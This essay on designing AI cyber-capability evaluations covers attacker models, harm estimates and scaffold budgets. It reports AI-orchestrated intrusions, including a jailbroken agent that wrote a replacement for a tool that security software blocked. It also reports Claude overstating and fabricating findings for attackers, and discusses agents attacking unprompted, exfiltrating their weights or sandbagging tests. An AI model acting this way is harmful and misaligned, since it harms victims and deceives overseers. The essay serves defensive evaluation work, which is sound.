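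The same version allowed for improvements through "widely accessible" techniques, which a footnote described as available to a moderately resourced group and not involving large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This description helps sort scaffolds. A downloaded agent with a few weeks of work on its prompts and tools would count as widely accessible, but a scaffold that depends on a large private collection of unpublished software flaws would not. However, version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed only as a capability for ongoing assessment. The clause on realistic attackers therefore applied to tests for weapons and automated AI research, and people designing hacking tests could at most use it as a guide.

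Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has no elicitation clause and still no threshold for cyberattacks. According to its change log, an early version specified some methods in numbers, such as using 1% of computing for elicitation. Anthropic replaced these with general requirements in October 2024 because specific methods could become outdated. One of the new requirements was to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The current version is even less specific. It mostly calls for strong arguments that risk is low and gives few details about the tests behind them.

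The current policy still describes attackers by their skill and money. One of its weapons thresholds concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. In a footnote there, Anthropic says it has in mind teams that are "realistic for real-world threat actors". This way of describing attackers would suit hacking tests well, but the policy doesn't apply it to them.

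### Ranking attackers by expected harm

If a team can afford only one or two tests, it needs some way of deciding which attacker comes first, and these texts don't provide one. A simple approach is to estimate how much harm the model would add through each group in a year:

added harm = actors × attempts per actor × added chance of success × loss per success.

The added chance of success is a form of uplift, measured on real attacks instead of test tasks. All the figures in the table below are invented.

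| Attackers | Actors | Attempts per actor | Added chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5,000 | 2 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Criminal teams | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | $2 million | $100 million |
| Novices, if the model helps them more | 5,000 | 2 | 0.25 | $50,000 | $125 million |

In the first row, novices make 10,000 attempts a year and the model adds 200 successes. The criminal teams make 1,000 attempts and gain 50 successes, but each one costs the victim forty times as much as a novice's success. On these figures, the criminal team should be the reference actor. If the novices' added chance of success rises to 0.25, perhaps because someone publishes a scaffold they can use, the novice should be the reference actor instead.

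If the novices' added chance of success is 0.20, they tie with the teams. To choose between the two, a tester only needs to know whether the novices' figure could plausibly be above 0.20. This also helps with a circularity, since the choice depends on the figure that the test is meant to measure. The tester can start with a low and a high guess and see whether the ranking changes between them. NIST recommends basing early estimates on similar models already in use. Once the test is done, its result replaces the guess.

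The formula assumes that the model affects only the chance of success, which is often wrong. NIST distinguishes three ways a model could increase attacks. Automation lets attackers do more in the same time, "attainment" makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people take part. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an operation's time. The same attackers could then carry out 25% more attacks, because each one takes only 80% as long.

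Adding this to the example more than doubles the teams' figure. Suppose they succeed in 20% of their attempts without the model, causing $400 million of harm a year. Raising their success rate to 25% adds $100 million, as in the table. Raising their attempts by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5 per team, also adds $100 million. The two together add $225 million, because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

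Accessibility matters more for the novices. If the model attracted 15,000 people who would otherwise never have tried, and novices succeeded only with its help, the added harm from novices would rise from $10 million to $40 million at the original success rate. A test that counts solved tasks can't detect either effect. The tester would also have to measure how much time the model saves the teams, and no agent run can show how many new novices the model would attract.

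Real effects are unlikely to be this regular. NIST points out that extra targets may be harder to break into than the earlier ones, which would make the increase smaller, and that cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would make it larger.

State operations fit the formula badly because they are few and some could do enormous damage. For such rare events, NIST suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack from 2% to 3%, it would add $200 million of expected harm, more than either group in the table. If it raised the chance to only 2.1%, it would add $20 million. No hacking test can distinguish these two cases, and some damage, such as harm to national security, is difficult to express in money. A government that tests for a state team will usually do so because of how bad the worst outcome could be, and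 a low ranking by expected harm isn't a good reason to drop the test.

### Published models and their disagreements

Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, using the same four factors as the formula. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each scenario, they estimated the yearly harm with little or no use of AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then collected estimates of how the factors would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the estimated ranges and combined the values into a yearly loss, which produced a spread of possible losses.

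For one of the scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts a year, how much damage) than about probabilities. Some of this difference is expected, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and quantities can. Their estimates also spread out as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable models. The experts varied widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty.

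This uncertainty makes it hard to rank attackers, because the order often depends on the counts. In the invented example, if there are three times as many novices as the tester assumed and each tries three times as often, their added harm rises from $10 million to $90 million, almost level with the criminal teams, even though the model and its scaffold haven't changed. To reduce the uncertainty, testers need data on how many attackers there are and what they do, which better hacking tests wouldn't provide.

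Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts so that they could cover all nine scenarios. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially for highly capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most. One human expert checked the resulting figures for implausible values, which is a fairly weak safeguard for that many estimates.

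In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled harm was higher with the leading AI systems of the time than without AI. Neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. If this is right, testers have no good default attacker and need to choose one for each scenario. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates are mostly machine-generated and describe systems from 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

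They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. That is also the best reason for a tester to write out the four factors. A reader who thinks novices should have come first can then say whether the count, the attempts, the success rate or the loss is wrong.

### When to test several attackers

One reference actor is enough if the decision concerns only one group, or if one group ranks far ahead under every reasonable set of figures. If the ranking changes within the range of plausible estimates, the tester should cover each group that could come first. In the example, this means testing both the novice and the criminal team, unless there is good reason to think the novices' added chance of success is well below 0.20.

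A developer also needs to test for several attackers when it is choosing between safeguards that stop different people. An identity check might be a good response if novices get a large uplift but a poor one if criminal teams do, so the developer can't tell from a single result whether it needs the check. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a sensible check on the final list, which required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that posed a substantial risk.

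Adding an attacker often takes little extra work, because attackers can share scaffolds. If a novice and a hacktivist would install the same agent, one set of runs can cover both, and the tester only needs to adjust the number of attempts and measure a second baseline. Two scaffolds might be enough for four or five attackers. NIST suggests starting with cheaper automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the first results are inconclusive or indicate a risk.

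Results for different attackers should stay separate. Averaging a novice's uplift of 25 percentage points with a team's 20 gives a number that describes neither. If a decision-maker needs a single total, adding up the expected harm at least accounts for how many attackers are in each group and how much damage they do.

Skilled hackers usually have better tools, but an employee of an AI company who misuses its model may know little about hacking and still have an excellent scaffold that colleagues built. Anthropic includes malicious insiders with the highest levels of access in its recommendations for companies whose AI can automate research, and notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product. To represent such an insider, a test would have to combine the developer's best scaffold with a beginner's baseline, which would be a mistake for almost any other attacker.

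### When no human is attacking

While doing other work, an agent might also break into a system that nobody asked it to attack. The tester then has no attacker to describe. Samwald and colleagues treat this mainly under "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list this risk separately from cyber offence, and they also count a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage among the insider threats a company must guard against. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and are misaligned, meaning they might pursue goals their developers never intended. It expects this threshold to matter first inside major AI companies.

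In these cases the reference is the deployed agent, with the scaffold, permissions and computing budget that its developer gives it. The EU code's second condition for elicitation already supports this choice, since a test can match the expected context of use without assuming a misuse actor.

The developer's engineering isn't hidden help here, because the agent has it in deployment. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent overnight, and each copy can read the company's code, run programs and leave notes for the others. Testing a single copy with a limit of 100 commands and no shared notes would probably understate what these agents could do. A tester could also overstate it by installing a collection of attack programs, which is hidden help unless the deployed agents could download or write those programs themselves.

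The instructions need to change too. A normal hacking test shows whether a model can attack when told to. To find out whether it would attack without being told to, the tester has to give it ordinary work and watch what it does. Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. They also want elicitation to minimise the risk of deception, for example by a model that deliberately performs badly in tests. Deception matters more when there is no human attacker, because an agent that recognises a test could behave well until it is over.

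The harm formula still works if the agent's runs replace the actors and the share of runs in which it starts an attack replaces the attempts. If a company makes 10 million runs a year and one in a million leads to an attack, that is ten attacks a year. A test could easily miss a tendency this rare. Even if 3,000 realistic runs produced no attempted attacks, that would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At a rate of one in 1,000, the company would see 10,000 attacks a year.

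## Finding out what tooling attackers have

When a person is behind an attack, the choice of scaffold depends on a claim about that person, such as that a criminal team could build it. It's better to check that claim against what attackers of that kind have used, bought or built than to assume it, and there is now enough public evidence to do this for some kinds of attacker.

For each known case, a tester should record who built the tooling, which parts they used and how much work people still did during the attack. If an operator corrected the agent every few minutes, the case is weak evidence about a scaffold that runs unsupervised.

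### What AI companies see

An AI company can read what attackers typed into its service, so its reports are often the most detailed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them before Anthropic banned its accounts.

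GTG-1002 built its own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The framework split an attack into small technical tasks for several copies of the agent, tracked their progress and collected the results. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source security programs. The group focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software.

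Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20% of the work. They chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as going from scanning a system to breaking into it. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers also had to check Claude's results carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data.

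These estimates cover running the attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many people built the framework or how long it took, which a tester would most like to know. But the case does show that at least one state-linked group has built a custom scaffold for attacking networks, largely from free parts, so testers no longer have to assume that much. MITRE also lists the campaign in its public catalogue, but that entry follows Anthropic's account and shouldn't count as a second source.

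Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal with a much simpler set-up. This person used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The scaffold was the ordinary commercial product, running on an operating system made for security testing, plus one instruction file. The file contained a cover story about authorised work, detailed attack methods and rules for choosing targets. Claude Code still made many decisions, including which data to take, although Anthropic later wrote that people had remained very much involved in directing the operation.

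Anyone can create an instruction file, but writing its contents may take expertise. The file in this case contained the criminal's preferred methods, which suggests some experience, but a novice could have copied them or asked a model for them. A tester who wants to cite this case as evidence about novices would need to know where the methods came from.

Individual cases don't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over the year to March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, so an off-the-shelf coding agent is a realistic choice for a wide range of attackers. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may overrepresent agent users because agents tend to leave longer records.

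Most of these attackers used the model to prepare for attacks. About two thirds developed malware with it, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 had shown that a scaffold could carry out a whole attack that year, but this wasn't the usual way of misusing Claude.

Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their rating of an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of their risk score. Their prediction about scaffolding is plausible, but it is based on very few cases, mainly GTG-1002, which received the maximum score although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did.

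Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider keeps logs. They can also split an attack between several companies' models, so that each company sees only a fragment. The essay also notes that companies publish what they find when it suits them.

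### What attackers leave on open servers

Investigators sometimes find an attacker's own server unprotected, with the tools and notes still on it. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is based on such a find. It describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords on login pages that were open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

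AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used commercial language models to help write a large collection of custom tools, including one that mapped a victim's network and ran open-source scanners on it. The code worked for this purpose but broke easily in unusual situations. The models also wrote step-by-step attack plans, which the attacker could follow. But the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan, and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks.

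According to a feature in Assured (2026), the attacker was using HexStrike, a public tool that connects models to security programs, in December 2025 and had switched to a custom system within eight weeks. The new system sent data from victims' networks to models such as DeepSeek and Claude, which returned attack plans. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* cites logs in which one deployment worked through 2,516 targets.

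Two finds from late 2026 involve much more autonomous agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a survey of attackers' use of AI. On an exposed server, Google's analysts found a set of agents that compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence with no human involvement. The configuration included a comment describing the system as a pilot.

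The other find was an agent's working directory, which held more than 70 session transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that a custom framework running on a DeepSeek model spent over two weeks attacking a telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. The operator set the limits of the attack and otherwise sent brief messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

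Malbear Labs, which found the directory, did not link the operator to a state or say in its post whether it checked the agent's claims with any victim. Claude exaggerated its results when GTG-1002 used it, so a tester should be careful with an agent's own account of what it stole. The transcripts are much better evidence of what the scaffold consisted of and how little the operator did.

Attackers sometimes step in while their agents are working. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a case in which a chat message started an agent, which switched to another target by itself when its first attack failed. When the agent then ran into login barriers, the attacker took over by hand. A test without human intervention would underestimate this attacker, even if it copied the attacker's scaffold exactly.

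Open servers can reveal tooling built on any company's model, so they show some of what the providers' logs miss. This evidence is biased toward careless attackers. AWS attributes its unusually complete view of the firewall campaign to the attacker's poor security.

### What criminals buy and sell

Testers can learn from forums and underground shops what attackers can get without building anything, such as stolen access to language models. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German summary of Google's survey, gives prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, which also offer models with their safeguards disabled. The invented novice with $200 could buy between 8 million and 2 billion tokens at these prices. The range is wide, presumably because the models differ, but it gives a tester some basis for setting a limit on attempts.

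Criminals sell finished attack software too. Anthropic lists a case where someone used AI to create ransomware and sold it as a service. The buyers don't need to know how to make ransomware, or even how to get a model to make it.

An advertisement for a tool is weak evidence of its quality. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that criminals often sell poor tools for a quick profit, and that skilled attackers rarely trade or talk where these tools are advertised. It also cites research on conversations from the first half of 2025 in which criminals were generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. Those conversations are too old to show what criminals think now, but they do show that a tool can be on sale for some time before many attackers want it.

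### What anyone can download

Public hacking agents are the easiest tooling to study, because a tester can install one and measure it. Most of their makers present them as tools for testing one's own security, but attackers also use them.

The FBI issued an alert in November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source agent that attackers had been using since at least August. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. If that is right, the scaffold available to novices has improved a great deal. But the statement only describes what the tool makes possible and gives no figures for how often beginners succeed with it.

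CyberStrikeAI, another open-source project, has appeared in several attacks. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one campaign. The same outlet's *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked the tool to an attack on an internet provider, in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes. These cases show that attackers already have a scaffold with many sub-agents, so a tester can realistically include one.

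A security researcher found more cases by searching the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform, that users had accidentally left exposed. He had found about 12 malicious uses since 2 October 2026, according to *هوش مصنوعی یک تنه بیش از ۱۰۰ شرکت را هک کرد*, a summary of a Reuters report by the Iranian agency Mehr News. In one, a Chinese-speaking hacker left nearly all the work to agents, which broke into more than 100 companies.

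According to Help Net Security, public frameworks like these can find and exploit simple weaknesses and change tactics when a target responds. They also leave recognisable traces, so their users are easier to catch. A test that doesn't account for detection would miss this drawback.

The public version of a tool may differ from the one an attacker runs. IT-Administrator reports that someone used a modified version of one public framework to scan many organisations in Asia. HexStrike's maker also held back parts of the toolset from the public version for fear of helping attackers. Download counts don't show how many attackers use a tool, because defenders download it too. To check whether a tool is available to the reference actor, a tester can give someone with the actor's skills a clean computer and the actor's time limit, and see whether they get the tool working.

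### How long scaffolds take to build

If nobody has seen an attacker use a scaffold like the tester's, the tester can still estimate whether the attacker could build it. There are few published figures on how long this takes. The UK AI Security Institute spent the two weeks mentioned earlier improving an existing scaffold. The firewall attacker took up to eight weeks to move from a public tool to a custom system, with a lot of help from AI, and was also breaking into networks for part of that time.

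Suppose the tester roughly estimates that the scaffold takes eight person-weeks to build. The invented criminal team has four people for six weeks, or 24 person-weeks, so building it would use a third of the team's labour. The team can spare that much if it can reuse the scaffold. The invented novice has only two weekends, or four days, to do 40 days of work, and would have to build ten times as fast.

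Testers could produce better figures by logging the hours they spend on their own scaffolds. They should separate ordinary programming from work that takes hacking knowledge, because an attacker may have one skill without the other. They should also leave out time spent on scoring and on comparing models, since attackers need neither.

Attackers have some extra work, however. The agent that attacked the telecoms provider had a prompt of about 78,000 characters to stop the model from refusing. A tester with special access to a model without safeguards doesn't have to write such a prompt, so the tester may spend fewer hours than an attacker without that access would need.

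Build-time estimates also go out of date quickly, because the same scaffold takes fewer hours to build as models write more of the code. An estimate from last year is probably too high. Comparing only finished scaffolds can make estimates too low, because it leaves out the people who gave up.

### Whether a novice has already built one

In the firewall campaign, an attacker who couldn't fix an attack that failed still ended up with a custom system that sent scan results to models and returned plans. This seems to contradict the premise that novices can't build scaffolds, and it does refute the strongest version, that building any scaffold takes an expert.

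But AWS's attacker could already run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, and seems to have followed academic research on hacking agents, so this person wasn't a complete beginner. It's also unclear how much of the result came from the custom tools. TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries*, citing the security company Team Cymru, attributes the breaches to CyberStrikeAI, which AWS doesn't mention. Both accounts could be right if the attacker combined this downloaded software with custom code, but then the result partly reflects what a novice can download.

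The number of firewalls breached is weak evidence of the scaffold's quality, because a program that tries common passwords on enough login pages will get into some of them, with or without a language model. Results against harder targets are better evidence, and the attacker mostly failed on those and moved on. The case therefore doesn't justify giving a novice a scaffold that security specialists have tuned for weeks.

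A tester can reasonably give the novice a public agent, or a simple scaffold that a coding agent wrote at a novice's request. Tests with novices are needed to find out how well they do with either.

### How tools spread

Less skilled attackers can get tooling that others publish or sell, or have a model write it for them. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic predicted that the group's techniques would spread because the group had relied so heavily on ordinary tools. About a year later, Google reported that both criminals and suspected spies were using public frameworks.

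The public tools could have been developed independently of the state group's work. Within three months of Anthropic detecting the group, the firewall attacker was using HexStrike, which relies on the same connection standard as GTG-1002's framework. Similar designs were evidently already available, though they may not have worked equally well.

Official warnings come out after attackers have started using the tools. Attackers had been using ARTEX for at least three months when the FBI issued its alert. If a tester had waited for the alert before adding ARTEX to a novice's scaffold, the scaffold would have been out of date for all that time.

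Selling a tool spreads it less widely than publishing it, because buyers have to find the seller and pay. A sold tool can still matter more for a novice, since the seller may have already assembled it and may also run it as a service. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* raises the possibility that criminals will sell their agents instead of giving them away. Testers would then find it harder to see what novices have, because they can't easily inspect a product that is sold privately.

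When a model writes the tooling, an attacker doesn't need anyone to publish or sell it. A tester can represent this by letting the agent write programs during a run and keep them for later runs. The engineering then counts as the model's contribution, provided the tester doesn't repair the programs between runs.

### The tools nobody has seen

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that testing public tools "can at most provide a floor", because sophisticated attackers probably have better private ones. This has some direct support, since Google found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage. The available sources of evidence also tend to miss careful attackers, who protect their servers and may run models that no provider can monitor.

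The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Official counts like this one also miss attacks that nobody reported and attacks where investigators didn't recognise the agent.

If a public scaffold solves a task, a skilled team can very likely do at least as well, because the team could use the same scaffold. But the tester learns little about the team when the public scaffold fails.

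The argument is much weaker for a novice. A novice can't get private tools until someone shares, sells or leaks them, so what is public is close to everything the novice has. Public evidence may even overstate what novices have. After two software flaws became known in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online. They were probably written by language models, and Help Net Security reports that they didn't work. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish alarming cases.

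Taken too far, the lower-bound argument could justify any scaffold, since nobody can prove that a secret tool doesn't exist. The known cases give some idea of what is likely. GTG-1002 mainly connected standard programs, and *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also reports autonomous agents using standard tools in the campaigns it tracked. Private scaffolds may therefore often be better-assembled versions of public ones. This is a guess based on attackers who were noticed, and GTG-1002 was using an American company's monitored service, so a more careful group might work quite differently.

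A tester can't observe attackers' private tools, but can estimate what a team of attackers could build with its people, money and time. The estimate at least limits what the test can assume about those tools, and critics can challenge it.

### Grading the evidence

The evidence for each part of a scaffold can then receive one of four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Observed in use.** Attackers with similar skills and resources to the reference actor have used this part or a close equivalent.
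2. **Downloadable.** The part is public, or on sale at a price the actor can pay, and someone with the actor's skills can make it work.
3. **Buildable within budget.** Nobody has seen such an attacker use it, but an estimate of the labour and cost fits the actor's description.
4. **Merely conceivable.** The actor might have it, and there is no evidence beyond that.

The table applies the grades to the two invented attackers.

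| Part | Novice | Criminal team |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial coding agent | Observed in use | Observed in use |
| Public hacking agent | Downloadable | Observed in use |
| Simple scaffold written by a model | Merely conceivable | Observed in use |
| Scaffold that specialists tuned for weeks | Merely conceivable | Buildable within budget |
| Private collection of unpublished flaws | Merely conceivable | Merely conceivable |

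The attacker in the firewall campaign had more skill than the novice and up to eight weeks, so the campaign is not a strong reason to raise the novice's third grade. A tester could test that grade by asking a beginner to build a scaffold with a coding agent in two weekends. If the beginner succeeds, the grade becomes "buildable within budget". The novice's second grade is also provisional until someone with little training gets the public agent running.

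The grade "observed in use" should mean that the kind of attacker the test is about has been seen using the tooling. GTG-1002's framework meets that standard in a test about a state team, but it doesn't raise the grade in a test about a criminal team, which has to be based on other cases or on an estimate of the build time. For goods sold on underground markets, the seller's claim is often the only evidence that they work, and the tester should say so next to the grade.

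A complete scaffold gets the lowest grade given to any part it needs, and assembling the parts is itself graded as a part. The main result shouldn't include parts that are merely conceivable, but the tester can add them in a second run and report the result separately.

The grade measures only whether the attacker has the part. A widely used tool may be useless on hard targets, so the test still has to measure how well it works on them.

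Each grade needs a date, and a tester who reuses a scaffold after even a few months should check its grades again. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* notes that Google's previous report had found only early, partly automated efforts at scanning and attacking. By the next report, an attacker had automated the whole sequence.

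## Matching the scaffold to a skilled team

Once evaluators have judged that a criminal team could build a scaffold within its budget, they have to stay within that budget when they build it themselves. If they work twice as long or buy ten times as much computing power, they are testing a different attacker from the one they described.

### Turning resources into limits

The invented criminal team has four people, six weeks and $50,000. Suppose it puts a third of its labour into the scaffold, spends $10,000 on development and $20,000 on attacks, and plans to attack 100 victims. The tester can convert these figures into limits before anyone starts programming.

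| What the team has | Limit on the evaluators |
|---|---|
| Engineering time: 8 of its 24 person-weeks | 320 logged hours, including failed versions |
| Development money: $10,000 | $10,000 of computing for building and practice runs |
| Attack money: $20,000 for 100 victims | $200 of computing per target |
| Attempts: one at a live system, many at a private copy | One run on tasks that stand for live systems, and as many as $200 buys on the others |
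| Practice systems: public challenges and software it can download | The same, but none of the test tasks |
| Target-specific information: software versions, from scouting | Software versions in the instructions, and nothing from the solution |

Evaluators may work faster than the team, so their hours need some conversion. If they would build the same scaffold in half the time, they should stop after 160 hours. They can estimate the ratio by timing a programmer with the team's background on a small part of the work. Evaluators also tend to start from a scaffold they already own, and they should count the hours they spent on it unless the team could download something equivalent.

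The $200 budget per target is easier to apply. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the custom scaffold, ARTEMIS, cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 an hour with a mixture of models. At those 2025 prices, the team could run the GPT-5 version for about 11 hours per target, or the mixed-model version for a little over three.

Some evaluators already publish limits like these. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per run on hacking challenges, with an average of five runs for the newer models and ten for the older ones. A run that used all 2.5 million tokens would cost $62.50 at $25 per million, the highest underground price that Google's analysts found, so the criminal team could afford three runs per victim.

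A skilled team would also supervise its agents. In the state-linked campaign that Anthropic described, people approved the major steps. A test of a similar team could therefore allow a few minutes of human review per run, provided the reviewer does not know the solution.

Even a little information about the target can turn a failure into a success. After ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the human professionals found, the researchers retested it on four of them, with five levels of hints and up to two hours per level. It found each of the four at least once. It found a weakness in a mail server with any of the three more detailed hints but missed it with the two vaguest. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out these attacks and mainly had trouble spotting the opportunity. If scouting would give the reference actor only the machine's address, the tester should use the result from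 the vaguest hint.

### Keeping some tasks out of development

Evaluators can stay within all these limits and still give the agent an advantage no attacker has if they tune the scaffold on the test tasks. They run the agent, read the failed attempts, fix the scaffold and run it again on the same tasks. Some of the fixes would help on any target, but others help only on these tasks. An attacker who hasn't broken in yet has no answer key for the target and no score for comparing versions of the scaffold on it.

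This inflates the score even if nobody adds a hint. Suppose a scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 test tasks. The evaluators try 20 small changes that make no real difference, run each version once and keep the one with the highest score. That version will score about 65% on average, by luck.

To avoid this, evaluators can divide the tasks before they start, using one set to develop the scaffold and holding out the rest until it is finished. The lucky version from the example would fall back to about 50% on the held-out tasks. If the evaluators then change the scaffold because of that result, they need new held-out tasks.

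To make their two sets equally difficult, Wei and colleagues ran the unmodified agent ten times on each task, sorted the tasks into five groups by how often it succeeded, and drew from every group for both sets. Both sets came from the same practice site, though, so the held-out score represents an attacker who has practised on systems much like the target. If the reference actor couldn't do that, the held-out tasks should come from a different source.

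The rule needs an exception for attackers who can experiment on a private copy of the target, because they do learn from their failures. A test can let the agent, or an operator who doesn't know the solution, revise the agent's approach between attempts, as long as each try counts towards the limits on attempts and spending.

A task that the scaffold's builders have never seen may still be in the model's training data. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* uses expert-written challenges that the company keeps private so that models can't have memorised the answers. The success rate on the hardest challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes part of this increase to changes it made to its scaffolds over the same period, so the results don't show how much the models themselves improved.

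### What eight GPU-hours can add

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, identified five ways for an attacker to improve an agent without outside help.

| Method | What the attacker does | Works with only one attempt at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Starts the task again from scratch after a failure | No |
| More rounds | Lets each run continue for longer | Yes |
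| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its failed run and revise the instructions for the next | No |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs at practice tasks | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the steps of its scaffold, and keeps versions that do better on practice tasks | Yes |

The last column matters for targets that remember failures, such as the login page that locks accounts, and that the attacker therefore can't reset.

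The researchers put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download, in an existing scaffold from New York University. They started with the 100 *InterCode* challenges and removed ten that the agent couldn't solve for technical reasons, mostly because a server had gone offline. They used 54 of the remaining 90 for practice and held out the other 36.

The unmodified agent solved an average of 0.58 of the held-out tasks in one attempt of up to 20 rounds. The researchers gave their imagined attacker eight hours on one GPU, enough for 33 attempts of 20 rounds or 5 attempts of 50 rounds. It also covered 15 cycles of prompt refinement, which improved the agent more than any other method. Within this budget, the success rate could rise from 0.58 to above 0.81, the gain of more than 40% for under $36 mentioned earlier.

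The baseline is the success rate in one attempt, while the improved figure is the chance of succeeding at least once in several. Part of the 40% gain therefore comes from trying again, so it doesn't measure how much better the agent became at hacking. If every attempt at every task had a 58% chance of success, two attempts would succeed 82% of the time with no change to the agent. In practice, retrying helps less than this because failures cluster on the hard tasks.

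The researchers also made a fairer comparison, between prompt refinement and the same number of ordinary attempts. Prompt refinement did better, though it adds only one step, in which the model writes new advice for itself. A tester who measures only repeated attempts would therefore underestimate an attacker who can reset the target.

### With only one attempt

For a target that remembers failures, Wei and colleagues could use only the three methods that the attacker can prepare in advance or apply within a single run.

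Of the options compared, letting the agent run for more rounds took the least compute. Performance stopped improving at 40 rounds, which took about 2.5 GPU-hours. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and more rounds don't fix that.

Self-training used 7.1 GPU-hours. The researchers collected 33 successful runs from the practice tasks and fine-tuned the model on them. Five passes through this set improved results on the held-out tasks. After ten passes, the model did better at single attempts on the practice tasks, but its solutions became more alike, so extra attempts helped it less.

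Workflow refinement took about 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the final test, so the budget allowed only three redesigns. The best workflow beat the original in single attempts, but results varied a lot from one redesign to the next because a single practice score gave the model little information about what to fix.

The two preparatory methods use most of the budget before the attack begins. The researchers concluded that with so little computing power, the main risk comes from what attackers can do during an attack on a resettable target. A tester should therefore report results for resettable and one-attempt targets separately and shouldn't apply the 40% gain to one-attempt targets.

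These costs don't match an attacker's exactly. They include evaluating the agent on the test set, which an attacker wouldn't need to do. But the self-training figure covers only one training run, and an attacker might try several settings before finding one that works.

The scores are now out of date. The model was far from the strongest even in 2025, and the tasks were at high-school level. By 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had become too capable for AISI's much harder test suite. The method is still useful because it starts with an attacker's budget and compares ways to spend it.

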